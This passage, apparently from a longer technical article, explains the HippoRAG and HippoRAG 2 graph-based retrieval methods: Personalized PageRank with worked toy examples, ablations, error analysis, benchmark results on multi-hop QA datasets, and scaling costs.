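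Specificity favours rare phrases much more strongly than inverse document frequency does. In a pool of 11,656 passages, a phrase that occurs in one passage gets 100 times the specificity of a phrase that occurs in 100. Inverse document frequency, in its basic form, is the logarithm of the total number of passages divided by the number that contain the phrase, and it gives the first phrase only about twice the weight of the second. In their main ablations, which remove or swap one part of the system, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues removed specificity but did not try inverse document frequency in its place. Without specificity, recall@2 fell from 40.9% to 37.6% on MuSiQue and hardly changed on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Favouring rare phrases therefore helps on some questions, but a less steep weight may work better. *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026) nevertheless uses a similar rule, dividing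 an entity's score by the number of text chunks that connect to it.

### Personalized PageRank

PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, scores each page by how often a surfer would visit it while following links at random and now and then jumping to a random page. In the personalized version, the surfer jumps only to chosen pages. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues took this version from Haveliwala's 2002 work on web search that adapts to a topic. In HippoRAG, the pages are phrases, the links are the edges of the graph, and the surfer jumps only to the seed nodes.

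The scores x satisfy

x = (1 − α) · e + α · x T

Here e holds the restart probabilities, which are zero for every node except the seeds, and T is the transition matrix. If all edges count equally, the entry of T for a move from node i to node j is one divided by the number of i's neighbours if an edge joins i and j, and zero otherwise. At each step the walk moves to a random neighbour with probability α and returns to a seed with probability 1 − α. To solve the equation, a computer starts with a guess for x, puts it into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

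The constant α is the damping factor, which HippoRAG sets to 0.5. The term usually means the probability of continuing, as in TigerGraph's graph database manual, *Personalized PageRank*, where the default is 0.85. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues describe it as the probability of restarting, but at 0.5 the two probabilities are equal. The researchers chose this value and the 0.8 threshold for synonymy edges using 100 MuSiQue training questions, and report that performance was rather robust to changes in both.

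The damping factor determines how far the search reaches. The same scores come from adding up walks of every length from the seeds, with a weight of (1 − α) · αᵏ for walks of k steps:

x = (1 − α) · Σ αᵏ · e Tᵏ

With α = 0.5, walks that never leave the seed get half of the total weight, one-step walks get a quarter and two-step walks get an eighth. Walks of three or more steps get the remaining eighth, compared with 61% at α = 0.85. A low α keeps the search near the entities in the question, but makes retrieval somewhat worse for questions with three or four hops. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) also sets α to 0.5, to keep the walk in a local neighbourhood.

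### A worked example

The following graph is an illustration made small enough to solve by hand, and its numbers do not come from a run of HippoRAG. It has four nodes and three undirected edges, which the walk can follow both ways:

- Alhandra and Vila Franca de Xira (his birthplace)
- Alhandra and Lisbon (also in his birthplace, "Vila Franca de Xira, Lisbon")
- Vila Franca de Xira and Lisbon District (the town's location)

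The only seed is Alhandra, and α is 0.5. Alhandra has two neighbours, so a walk that leaves it goes to each with probability 1/2. Vila Franca also has two neighbours. Lisbon and Lisbon District have one each, so a walk that leaves either of them has to go back the way it came. Writing A, V, L and D for the scores of Alhandra, Vila Franca, Lisbon and the District gives four equations:

A = 1/2 + 1/2 · (V/2 + L)

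V = 1/2 · (A/2 + D)

L = 1/2 · A/2

D = 1/2 · V/2

The last two give L = A/4 and D = V/4. Putting D into the second equation gives V = 2A/7, and therefore D = A/14. The four scores must add up to 1, so A · (1 + 2/7 + 1/4 + 1/14) = 1 and A = 28/45. Repeated substitution, starting with the whole score on Alhandra, approaches the same solution:

| Round | Alhandra | Vila Franca | Lisbon | Lisbon District |
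|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.203 | 0.172 | 0.031 |
| Final | 28/45 = 0.622 | 8/45 = 0.178 | 7/45 = 0.156 | 2/45 = 0.044 |

Vila Franca and Lisbon receive the same share from Alhandra, but Vila Franca ends with a slightly higher score because walks that continue to the District come back through it.

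To score the passages, HippoRAG multiplies these values by the matrix of phrase counts. For each passage this means adding up the scores of its phrases, counting a phrase again each time it recurs. Suppose there are three passages and each mentions its phrases once:

| Passage | Phrases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On the footballer | Alhandra, Vila Franca de Xira, Lisbon | 43/45 = 0.956 |
| On the town | Vila Franca de Xira, Lisbon District | 10/45 = 0.222 |
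| On the city of Lisbon | Lisbon | 7/45 = 0.156 |

The passage on the town ranks second because of a fact in the footballer passage, even though the town passage does not mention Alhandra and the question does not mention the town.

However, the passage on the town only narrowly outscores the passage on Lisbon. If the Lisbon passage mentioned the city twice, its score would rise to 14/45 and it would rank above the passage on the town. HippoRAG's formula has no constants like those in BM25 that limit the gain from repeated terms.

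### Questions that name two entities

When a question has several seeds, each node's score is a weighted average of the scores it would get from each seed alone, so a node close to two seeds gets a contribution from both. This is how HippoRAG can find the Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's disease.

Suppose that in another toy graph, the seeds Stanford and Alzheimer's each have four neighbours and share just one, Thomas Südhof. With equal restart probabilities and α = 0.5, each seed scores 1/3 and Südhof scores 1/12. The other six neighbours, each connected to only one seed, score 1/24 each, half as much as Südhof.

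Südhof's lead shrinks when HippoRAG turns phrase scores into passage scores. A passage that names Stanford and Südhof gets 1/3 + 1/12, or 0.417, while one that names Stanford and a different professor gets 1/3 + 1/24, or 0.375. Most of each score comes from "Stanford", which both passages contain. In Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' example, HippoRAG still ranked the passage on Südhof first, followed by those on Karl Deisseroth and Robert Sapolsky.

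They call this a path-finding question, because many paths lead out from Stanford and from Alzheimer's and the search has to find one that connects them. The Alhandra question is path-following, since a person has only one birthplace and the search just has to find it. A system that searches, reads and searches again can answer path-following questions, but it has no obvious next step when its first search returns a list of Stanford professors.

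### What the walk ignores

Once the seeds are chosen, the rest of the question does not affect the ranking. "In which district was Alhandra born?" and "Which clubs did Alhandra play for?" both name only Alhandra, so they produce the same seed, walk and list of passages. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues recognize this as one of the method's main limitations, and missing context from the question was the largest category in their error analysis.

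Syahfaril and colleagues point out that Personalized PageRank also ignores the relations the language model writes in each triple, such as "born in" or "is a municipality in". The edges to Alhandra's birthplace and former club therefore count the same. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggested in 2024 that relations could guide the search, and several later systems have tried it.

### Well-connected nodes

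Because a walk divides its probability among all the neighbours of a node, the share for each one falls as the number of neighbours grows. Suppose the Alhandra node gains eight more neighbours that have nothing to do with the question, such as clubs and teammates, each connected only to Alhandra. A walk that leaves Alhandra now reaches Vila Franca one time in ten instead of one time in two. Solving the equations again gives:

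| | Two neighbours | Ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Alhandra | 0.622 | 0.657 |
| Vila Franca de Xira | 0.178 | 0.038 |
| Lisbon | 0.156 | 0.033 |
| Lisbon District | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Each unrelated neighbour | – | 0.033 |
| Passage on the town | 0.222 | 0.047 |

Vila Franca's score falls by almost four fifths, and Lisbon's falls in the same proportion, so the original passages keep their order. But new passages now compete with them, and one that names two of the unrelated neighbours scores 0.066, higher than the passage on the town. A reader that receives only the top few passages may then not get the one it needs.

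Node specificity cannot fix this because it changes how the restarts are divided among several seeds, and here there is only one. It also has no effect on a well-connected node that the walk reaches after leaving the seeds.

*Breaking the Static Graph* (Lau, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in HippoRAG's successor, HippoRAG 2, whose graph also includes passages as nodes. Its example is the question of which university Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attended. The walk should go from Curie to Gabriel Lippmann and on to the École Normale Supérieure, but much of its probability goes along general edges, such as the one from Curie to radioactivity. Still more goes to nodes such as "Nobel Prize" and "French", because so many other nodes lead to them.

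Their remedy is to change the edge weights for each question. For the most important seeds, a language model reads the question and a short description of each neighbour and rates the connection as irrelevant, weak, high or direct. The system multiplies the edge's weight by a number based on the rating, then runs the usual walk. In the toy graph with ten neighbours, cutting the eight unrelated edges to a tenth of their weight would raise Vila Franca from 0.038 to 0.129, most of the way back to its original 0.178. Lau and colleagues report modest gains in recall and larger ones in all-recall. The method needs more language model work on every question than HippoRAG, which makes only one short call.

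*MemGraphRAG* uses a correction that takes less computation. It divides the starting weight of its most general nodes, which represent types of entity, by the logarithm of one plus their number of connections. A node with 100 connections therefore starts with about half the weight of a node with 10. This penalty is much gentler than node specificity, but it too applies only to the starting weights, so the walk can still spread out at any well-connected node it reaches later.

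SHREK, a system by Syahfaril and colleagues, does not use the walk. It explores outward from the seeds for a limited number of steps, uses relation labels to discard edges that do not fit the question, and scores each chain of passages as a whole. Its answers scored within 1.1 F1 points of HippoRAG 2's on average over seven test sets, but 9.7 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA, partly because it failed to reach some of the passages. SHREK also lacks HippoRAG 2's language model for filtering triples and its fallback dense search, so the walk may account for only some of the difference.

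## HippoRAG's test results and errors

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues published HippoRAG's first results in 2024. They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of the three standard test sets, with collections of 6,119 to 11,656 passages, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the triples. Compared with ColBERTv2, the strongest ordinary retriever they tried, HippoRAG did much better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, slightly better on MuSiQue and slightly worse on HotpotQA.

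### Retrieval and answer scores

All figures are in per cent, and the same reader answered from the top five passages each time.

| Measure | System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@5 | ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| | HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| All-recall@5 | ColBERTv2 | 16.1 | 37.1 | 59.0 |
| | HippoRAG | 22.4 | 75.7 | 57.9 |
| Answer F1 | No retrieval | 24.1 | 39.6 | 42.8 |
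| | ColBERTv2 | 26.4 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| | HippoRAG | 29.8 | 59.5 | 55.0 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG found all the supporting passages for about twice as many questions as ColBERTv2. The gain on MuSiQue was modest. HippoRAG still missed at least one needed passage for more than three quarters of the questions, and the reader model's answers scored only 5.7 points higher than its answers without any passages.

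Some of these gaps are about the size of the sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for a mean F1 score on 1,000 questions is about four points wide, according to *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (2026). On MuSiQue, the intervals around the scores of 29.8 and 26.4 would overlap slightly, while the 16-point gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA is far too large to be due to chance. The MuSiQue gain is probably still real, because HippoRAG also improved recall@5 there, from 46.6% to 52.1%, when the researchers used Contriever instead of ColBERTv2 as the embedding model.

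HippoRAG scored about the same with either embedding model, which makes sense because it uses the model only to match short phrases. A better embedding model therefore helps it very little. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues reran HippoRAG in 2025 with NV-Embed-v2 and a newer extractor, its recall@5 on MuSiQue was 53.2%, compared with 69.7% for NV-Embed-v2 alone.

HippoRAG had lower recall than ColBERTv2 in the top two results on HotpotQA because it missed both supporting passages more often. Recall and all-recall scores show that the two systems found both passages about equally often (33.8% of questions for HippoRAG and 33.3% for ColBERTv2), but HippoRAG found neither for 12.8% of questions, compared with 3.9% for ColBERTv2. A dense retriever almost always finds the easy passage, whereas a walk that starts from the wrong node can miss both.

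A HippoRAG variant recovered this loss by averaging in dense retrieval scores when an entity has no close match in the graph. Its recall@5 was 80.0% on HotpotQA and 54.8% on MuSiQue, and it stayed at 89.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Why 2WikiMultiHopQA suits the method

Each paragraph in 2WikiMultiHopQA is the summary of one entity's Wikipedia article. Ho and colleagues generated the questions with a program that accepted a two-hop question only if the first paragraph mentioned the bridge entity and the second mentioned the answer. One question is why the founder of Versus died. The paragraph on Versus, a fashion line, names Gianni Versace as the founder, and the paragraph on Versace says that he was shot.

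The test meets the conditions HippoRAG needs, since the question names an entity that has its own paragraph, and that paragraph names the next entity. Any triple that joins Versus to Gianni Versace reproduces the link the program used to build the question, so the graph the language model extracts is nearly a copy of the graph used to build the test.

About half of the questions in the full set compare two things, such as which of two men lived longer. In the simpler ones, both supporting paragraphs are about entities that the question names, so a search by entity can find them without a graph walk. Ordinary documents seldom have one paragraph per entity, which is another reason to discount the 21-point gain in recall.

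### Comparison with IRCoT

IRCoT is a system in which a language model alternates between writing a sentence of reasoning and running a new search. The researchers tested it with ColBERTv2 as its retriever and then with HippoRAG, allowing up to two rounds on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and up to four on MuSiQue. Each cell gives recall@5 and answer F1.

| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
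|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG, one search | 51.9 / 29.8 | 89.1 / 59.5 | 77.7 / 55.0 |
| IRCoT with ColBERTv2 | 53.7 / 30.5 | 74.4 / 45.1 | 82.0 / 58.4 |
| IRCoT with HippoRAG | 57.6 / 33.3 | 93.9 / 62.7 | 83.0 / 59.2 |

A single HippoRAG search roughly matched IRCoT, which searches repeatedly, on MuSiQue, beat it easily on 2WikiMultiHopQA and lost to it on HotpotQA. Combining the two methods gave the best results on all three datasets, so the graph and the repeated searches find partly different passages.

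HippoRAG's main advantage was cost. Retrieval for 1,000 questions cost about $0.10 and took three minutes with HippoRAG, compared with $1 to $3 and 20 to 40 minutes with IRCoT. According to the paper's abstract, HippoRAG is 10 to 20 times cheaper, but the figures in its cost table work out to 10 to 30 times.

These figures leave out indexing, which cost $15 per 10,000 passages for HippoRAG and nothing for IRCoT. For a collection of that size, users would have to ask roughly 5,000 to 17,000 questions before HippoRAG became cheaper overall. A rarely used archive might never receive that many.

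### Replacing parts of the system

To test what the walk contributes, the researchers replaced it with two simpler rules. The first scores only the seed nodes, so a passage ranks by which of the question's entities it contains. The second also gives a small share of the score to each seed's direct neighbours. In separate tests, they kept the walk and replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with other extractors. Each cell gives recall@2 and recall@5.

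| Version | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HippoRAG | 40.9 / 51.9 | 70.7 / 89.1 | 60.5 / 77.7 |
| Seeds only | 37.1 / 41.0 | 59.1 / 61.4 | 55.9 / 66.2 |
| Seeds and direct neighbours | 25.4 / 38.5 | 53.4 / 74.7 | 47.8 / 64.5 |
| Triples from REBEL | 31.7 / 39.6 | 63.1 / 76.5 | 43.9 / 59.2 |
| Triples from Llama-3.1 8B | 40.8 / 51.9 | 62.5 / 77.5 | 59.9 / 75.1 |
| Triples from Llama-3.1 70B | 41.8 / 53.7 | 68.8 / 85.3 | 60.8 / 78.6 |

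Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that spreading the score to neighbours without the walk is worse than not spreading it at all. That holds for recall@2 on every dataset and for recall@5 on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA, spreading to neighbours raised recall@5 from 61.4% to 74.7%. The second passage there is usually one step from the first, so even crude spreading brings it into the top five, though it also pushes other supporting passages out of the top two. The full walk beat both methods on every dataset at both cutoffs.

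Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with REBEL, an older model trained specifically to extract relations, cut average recall@5 from 72.9% to 58.4%. On MuSiQue, REBEL produced about half as many triples as GPT-3.5 Turbo (52,102 against 107,448) and used far fewer different relations (269 against 21,714). The researchers attribute the lower recall to REBEL's tendency to leave out triples about general concepts. The larger Llama model, which can be run locally, did slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on two of the three datasets.

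### A hundred errors on MuSiQue

The researchers sorted 100 of HippoRAG's errors on MuSiQue by cause. They attributed 48 to the step that extracts only named entities from the question, 28 to missing or incorrect triples, and 24 to the walk over the graph. With a sample of 100, the 48% figure could easily be ten points off in either direction.

One question in the largest group is "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?" HippoRAG extracted "Windows 8" and dropped the browser, so nothing directed the walk toward passages about browsers. Another question concerns the person who discovered that each element's atoms have a unique number of protons. HippoRAG extracted only "protons" and returned passages on uranium, chemical elements and the history of nuclear weapons. ColBERTv2, which uses the whole question, returned more relevant passages on atomic number, atomic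 theory and the atomic nucleus.

Ignoring the rest of the question sometimes helps HippoRAG. A third question asks about a navigator who explored the coast of the region where the boxer Sergio Villanueva was later born. HippoRAG found the passage on Villanueva, while ColBERTv2 returned passages about Spanish navigators.

In the errors the researchers attribute to the walk, the entities and triples were correct. One question was how many refugees emigrated to the European country with which the Huguenots felt a kinship. The walk started from "European" and "Huguenots", but the collection has several passages on very similar topics, and the graph search could not pick out the right one.

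Even the successful Alhandra search shows a mild form of this. Its fourth and fifth results were passages on the Huguenots and East Timor, probably because both repeat the word "Portuguese", which is a neighbour of Alhandra in the graph.

The walk errors and the entity errors, which make up 72 of the 100, therefore share a cause, because in both the search ignores most of the question. A later experiment with HippoRAG 2, which matches the whole question against triples, supports this. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues switched it back to matching only entities, its recall@5 on MuSiQue fell from 74.7% to 53.8%.

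### Errors in the triples

The remaining 28 errors began when the language model built the graph. One question asks which company owns the label behind the song "Don't Let Me Wait Too Long". GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote no triple containing the title, perhaps because the title is so long, so the search lacked its natural starting point. Another passage gives the years of the Mexican–American War in brackets, but the model wrote no triple for either date. The researchers say that models routinely ignore dates.

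To measure such losses, the researchers compared the models' output with 239 correct triples from 20 MuSiQue passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a precision of 68.4% and a recall of 55.2%, for an F1 of 61.1. Its F1 was 71.8 on the ten shortest passages and 53.9 on the ten longest. The drop is large, though each group is very small. The researchers suspect that longer passages have more complex sentences. Splitting the passages further would separate sentences that depend on each other.

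Extraction scores only partly predict retrieval performance. Llama-3.1 70B had a lower extraction F1 than GPT-3.5 Turbo (57.6) but retrieved slightly better on two test sets.

Other studies report much higher scores for extracted triples. *Beyond Chunks and Graphs* (2025) reports a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 98.2% from a manual check of 50 documents from 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 33 of the documents had at least one error, mostly a missing triple or several facts merged into one. In *AutoSchemaKG*, Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025) had the language model DeepSeek-V3 judge triples extracted by a small Llama model, and most F1 scores were above 90. These figures are not comparable with the 61.1 because the studies used different texts and different criteria for correct and missing triples.

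Accurate triples can still leave out much of a passage's information. Bai and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about 200 Wikipedia passages and gave a language model either the passage, triples extracted from it or nothing. The model answered 99.3% correctly with the passage and 46.3% with nothing. It scored 65.1% with triples that link one entity to another, which are the closest to HippoRAG's, 92.7% with triples that describe events, and 93.3% with both kinds. HippoRAG uses triples only to find passages, so such losses affect only its search.

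False triples seem to be rarer than missing ones. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found faults in 2.4% of 6,014 triples. Most of the faulty triples were only loosely supported by the evidence. Of all the triples, 0.65% had no basis in the evidence and 0.27% distorted the relation, for instance by reversing cause and effect. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives an example in which an extractor may turn the statement that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity into a triple stating that he did.

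Such an error would be serious for a system that answers from its triples. It does less harm in HippoRAG, where the walk doesn't use the relation's label and the reader model receives the original sentence. A missing triple is worse because it can remove the only path to a passage.

### Path-finding questions

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that HippoRAG is most promising for path-finding questions, such as the one about the Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's disease. The answer to such a question must fit two clues.

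The researchers wrote these questions by starting from the answer. For the Stanford question, they picked a professor at random, noted his university and research topic, and collected distractors for each from Wikipedia. They wrote three more questions in similar ways, about a book, a war film and a leukaemia drug.

HippoRAG ranked the professor and the drug, chlorambucil, first. It ranked the book's author, Mark Haddon, third and the film, *Black Hawk Down*, fourth. ColBERTv2 and IRCoT found none of these. IRCoT did retrieve the film's director, Ridley Scott, but mainly because its language model had learned about him in training. For the drug, it guessed venetoclax, which also treats leukaemia, although no passage linked it to the mechanism in the question.

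These four cases show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. A system that succeeds half the time would get all four right one time in 16. The cases were also not a random sample. The researchers chose the clues and assembled the passages themselves, and they report no overall score for questions of this kind.

The standard test sets also do not establish how well HippoRAG handles "intersection" questions, in which the answer must meet several conditions at once. *HopWeaver* (2025) lists these as a known type, but identifies bridge and comparison questions as the fundamental types in the main benchmarks. A convincing test would need a few hundred intersection questions written by someone other than HippoRAG's designers.

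### Larger collections

The largest collection in the 2024 experiments had only 11,656 passages. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues called scale perhaps the most important limitation, because they had not shown that the graph stays efficient or accurate as it grows.

Cost is the smaller obstacle. At $15 per 10,000 passages, indexing the 21 million passages used by the original RAG system would cost about $31,500. *RAS* (2025), which presents a rival system, estimates $25,000 to $55,000 for all of Wikipedia. Prices have since fallen, and by 2025 the HippoRAG team could index the 11,656 MuSiQue passages for under $2. At that rate, indexing 21 million passages would cost less than $4,000.

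Indexing is still slow. In *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), HippoRAG took about 20 hours to index five million tokens of text and 28 hours to index ten million. Bai and colleagues used 14,300 GPU hours to build a graph of English Wikipedia with 1.5 billion edges, though their graph includes events and concepts that HippoRAG leaves out.

The two available tests of HippoRAG 2 give conflicting results on whether retrieval stays accurate as the collection grows. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 500 questions about the documents of a fictional company and added unrelated documents in stages. As the collection grew from 1,144 to 131,876 documents, HippoRAG 2's score for correct and complete answers fell from 66.2 to 41.0. Dense retrieval fell from 58.1 to 36.0, and BM25, which matches words, fell from 74.7 to 55.2.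 HippoRAG 2's lead over dense retrieval shrank, and it fell further behind BM25. However, the test favours BM25 because the questions contain exact terms and the distractors are similar in meaning but factually wrong.

*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) reports the opposite for questions about novels. As the text grew from 56,000 to 1.13 million tokens, HippoRAG 2's accuracy on complex reasoning stayed at about 54%, while ordinary RAG's dropped from 58.6% to 43.2%. But the largest collection in that test is smaller than the smallest in the company test (1.7 million tokens), so the results don't show what happens at 100 times the size.

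## HippoRAG 2

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues released HippoRAG 2, a redesign of HippoRAG, in 2025. It adds passages to the graph and uses the whole question, not only its named entities, to choose where the walk starts. It scores almost as well as the original on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the original was strong, and much better on most other tests.

### What prompted the redesign

In 2024 HippoRAG's strongest baseline was ColBERTv2, but larger embedding models soon outperformed HippoRAG. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues reran HippoRAG in 2025, its recall@5 on MuSiQue was 53.2%, compared with 69.7% for NV-Embed-v2 alone. Two other models of about the same size as NV-Embed-v2, GritLM and GTE-Qwen2, also beat HippoRAG by more than ten points.

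HippoRAG trailed NV-Embed-v2 by 17 points on HotpotQA and by 31 on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough to answer a question. It still led on the two datasets best suited to searching by name, by 14 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by a small margin on PopQA, which consists of simple questions about mostly obscure entities.

The researchers blame the method's focus on entities, which loses context both in building the graph and in processing the question. An independent comparison, *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025), also lists wrong or incomplete entity extraction as a main cause of HippoRAG's failures. In one of its examples, the question needed two entities but HippoRAG extracted only "Lyric Street Records", so the walk started from just that one.

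### Passages as nodes

The first HippoRAG had a graph of phrases and a separate matrix that turned phrase scores into passage scores. HippoRAG 2 still extracts triples and links similar phrases, but it also gives every passage its own node. An edge labelled "contains" joins each passage to every phrase the language model extracted from it. The random walk therefore scores passages directly, and the system ranks them by those scores.

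The new edges can also compensate for missing triples, which caused 28 of the 100 errors analyzed for the first HippoRAG. If the extractor had not linked Alhandra to Vila Franca de Xira but had used both names in other triples from the same passage, the walk could still go from Alhandra to the footballer passage and from there to the town.

For MuSiQue, the graph has 85,288 phrase nodes and 11,656 passage nodes. Triples supply 140,830 edges and passages 132,586, but the other 1,125,951, about 80% of the total, are synonymy edges. That is 13 per phrase, compared with two in the first HippoRAG's graph. The similarity threshold for adding them is still 0.8, so NV-Embed-v2 presumably scores many more pairs of phrases above it than ColBERTv2 did. The researchers did not test whether the graph needs so many synonymy edges.

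The HippoRAG 2 paper again cites the brain as inspiration. The phrase nodes resemble sparse coding, in which a few active neurons represent something compactly, and the passage nodes resemble dense coding, in which many neurons represent it with more redundancy.

### Matching the question to triples

HippoRAG 2 uses an embedding model to compare the whole question with every triple in the graph and return the five closest, instead of extracting entities from the question as HippoRAG did. Because a triple includes a relation, this comparison can distinguish a fact about where someone was born from one about their job, which matching on the name alone cannot do.

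However, the closest triples are often irrelevant. In one example from the paper, the question is when the director of the film *The Ancestor* was born. Four of the five triples resemble the question because they give the birthdays of other directors, including Tsui Hark and Pablo Trapero. Only the fifth, (The Ancestor, directed by, Guido Brignone), helps.

A language model therefore filters the five triples. It is instructed to keep up to four that are relevant to the question, add none of its own, and return an empty list if none is relevant. For *The Ancestor*, it should keep only the triple about Brignone. The researchers tuned the prompt's instructions and examples automatically with DSPy, a software library for optimizing prompts. They call the filtering step recognition memory, after the human ability to recognize something on seeing it, as opposed to recalling it unaided.

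### Setting the restart probabilities

The walk can restart at two kinds of node. The first are phrases from the triples that pass the filter, at most five of them. Each phrase's score is the average score of the surviving triples that contain it. The second are the passages, all of them, each with a score based on its similarity to the question:

passage restart score = 0.05 × similarity score

HippoRAG 2 uses every passage as a seed because, in tests, this was better at finding the later passages in a chain than using only the best-matching ones. The walk is the same as in the original HippoRAG, with a damping factor of 0.5.

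They chose the weight of 0.05 on 1,000 validation questions from each of two data sets. The figures are recall@5 in per cent:

| Passage weight | MuSiQue | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| 0.05 | 80.5 | 76.9 |
| 0.1 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.3 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 76.4 |

The paper calls this weight crucial, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered scores by only 2.6 points on MuSiQue and half a point on Natural Questions.

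If no triple survives the filter, HippoRAG 2 skips the graph and returns the embedding model's ranking, so the filter's worst case is an ordinary dense search. The first HippoRAG always started its graph walk from some node, however poor the match.

### The Erik Hort question, step by step

NV-Embed-v2 alone failed on the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" because it did not rank the passage on Montebello, New York, among its top three. HippoRAG 2 first retrieves five triples about Hort. Two give his birthplace, one as Montebello and the other as New York, and the rest give his nationality, date of birth and occupation as a soccer player. The filter keeps the two about his birthplace.

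The three phrases in those two triples become seeds. Montebello gets a score of 1.0 and New York 0.989. Erik Hort occurs in both triples and gets the average of those two scores, 0.995. The three highest passage seeds are the passages NV-Embed-v2 had ranked highest: Erik Hort at 0.05, Horton Park at 0.031 and Hertfordshire at 0.028.

The walk returns the passages in this order: Erik Hort, Horton Park, Montebello, Hertfordshire and Hull County in Quebec. According to the Montebello passage, the village is in Rockland County, which is the answer.

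Matching the question to the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) completed the first hop before the walk began. The triple contains both the name in the question and the bridge entity, so the match made Montebello a seed. The walk then needed only one more step, from the Montebello node to the passage that contains it. On a question with three or four hops, the walk has to make more of the hops itself.

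Horton Park stayed in second place although it has nothing to do with Hort, probably because of its own restart score. A passage's own score counts in full, whereas in one step a seed phrase passes on half of its score, divided among its neighbours. If Montebello had 20 neighbours and all edges counted equally, its passage would gain 0.5 × 1.0 / 20 = 0.025 from this step. That is close to Horton Park's 0.031, so graph evidence and similarity to the question affect the ranking on roughly the same scale.

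Passages also carry more total weight than 0.05 suggests. The best passage scores exactly 0.05, so the system seems to rescale the similarities so that the highest is 1. If all 11,656 passages averaged only a tenth of that 0.05 score, their restart scores would total about 58, compared with 2.98 for the three phrases. About 95% of the restarts would then go to passages, spread very thinly. On this estimate, HippoRAG 2 works more like a dense search that the graph corrects than like the first HippoRAG, which searches from a few names.

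HippoRAG 2 retrieves better when it uses a better embedding model. On MuSiQue, it raised recall@5 from 63.6% to 68.8% with GTE-Qwen2, from 66.0% to 71.6% with GritLM and from 69.7% to 74.7% with NV-Embed-v2, a gain of about five points over each embedding model alone. The first HippoRAG hardly improved with a better embedding model.

### Results on seven data sets

The researchers added four data sets to the usual three. Natural Questions and PopQA test single facts. NarrativeQA has 293 questions about ten long narrative texts. LV-Eval has 124 multi-hop questions, and its makers replaced keywords and phrases so that a model could not answer from memory. NarrativeQA and LV-Eval have no recall scores because they lack annotated supporting passages. The reader model was Llama-3.3-70B throughout. All scores are percentages.

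| Data set | Recall@5: NV-Embed-v2 | Recall@5: HippoRAG 2 | F1: no retrieval | F1: HippoRAG | F1: NV-Embed-v2 | F1: HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 69.7 | 74.7 | 26.1 | 35.1 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.5 | 90.4 | 42.8 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | 94.5 | 96.3 | 47.3 | 63.5 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | – | – | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| Natural Questions | 75.4 | 78.0 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 61.9 | 63.3 |
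| PopQA | 51.0 | 51.7 | 32.5 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| NarrativeQA | – | – | 12.9 | 16.3 | 25.7 | 25.9 |

HippoRAG 2 beat NV-Embed-v2 on every measure in the table, though often by very little. RAPTOR, Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, which summarize or index the collection in other ways, all had a lower average F1 than NV-Embed-v2.

In their abstract, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues claim a 7% improvement on associative tasks, meaning multi-hop questions. This matches the average gain in recall@5 across the three standard sets, where the gains were 5.0 points on MuSiQue, 13.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.8 on HotpotQA. Two thirds of the average comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the set that suits graph methods best, and the average gain on the other two is 3.4 points. The first HippoRAG had the same recall@5 as HippoRAG 2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 90.4%, so the redesign did not improve recall there.

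The gains in answer F1 are smaller, at 2.9 points on MuSiQue, 9.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.2 on HotpotQA. The gain on LV-Eval is 3.1 points, but this is weak evidence because the test had only 124 questions. HippoRAG 2 matched the reference answer exactly on 12 of them and NV-Embed-v2 on 9.

### What the reader answers without any passages

Without retrieval, Llama-3.3-70B scored 47.3 F1 on HotpotQA and 54.9 on Natural Questions. Adding passages retrieved by NV-Embed-v2 raised its Natural Questions score by only seven points. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 41.0 and 52.7 without retrieval. Both models evidently learned many of the answers in training, which is unsurprising for questions based on Wikipedia.

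Poor passages can even do harm. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama-3.3-70B scored 42.8 with no passages and 41.9 with those from Contriever, an older embedding model.

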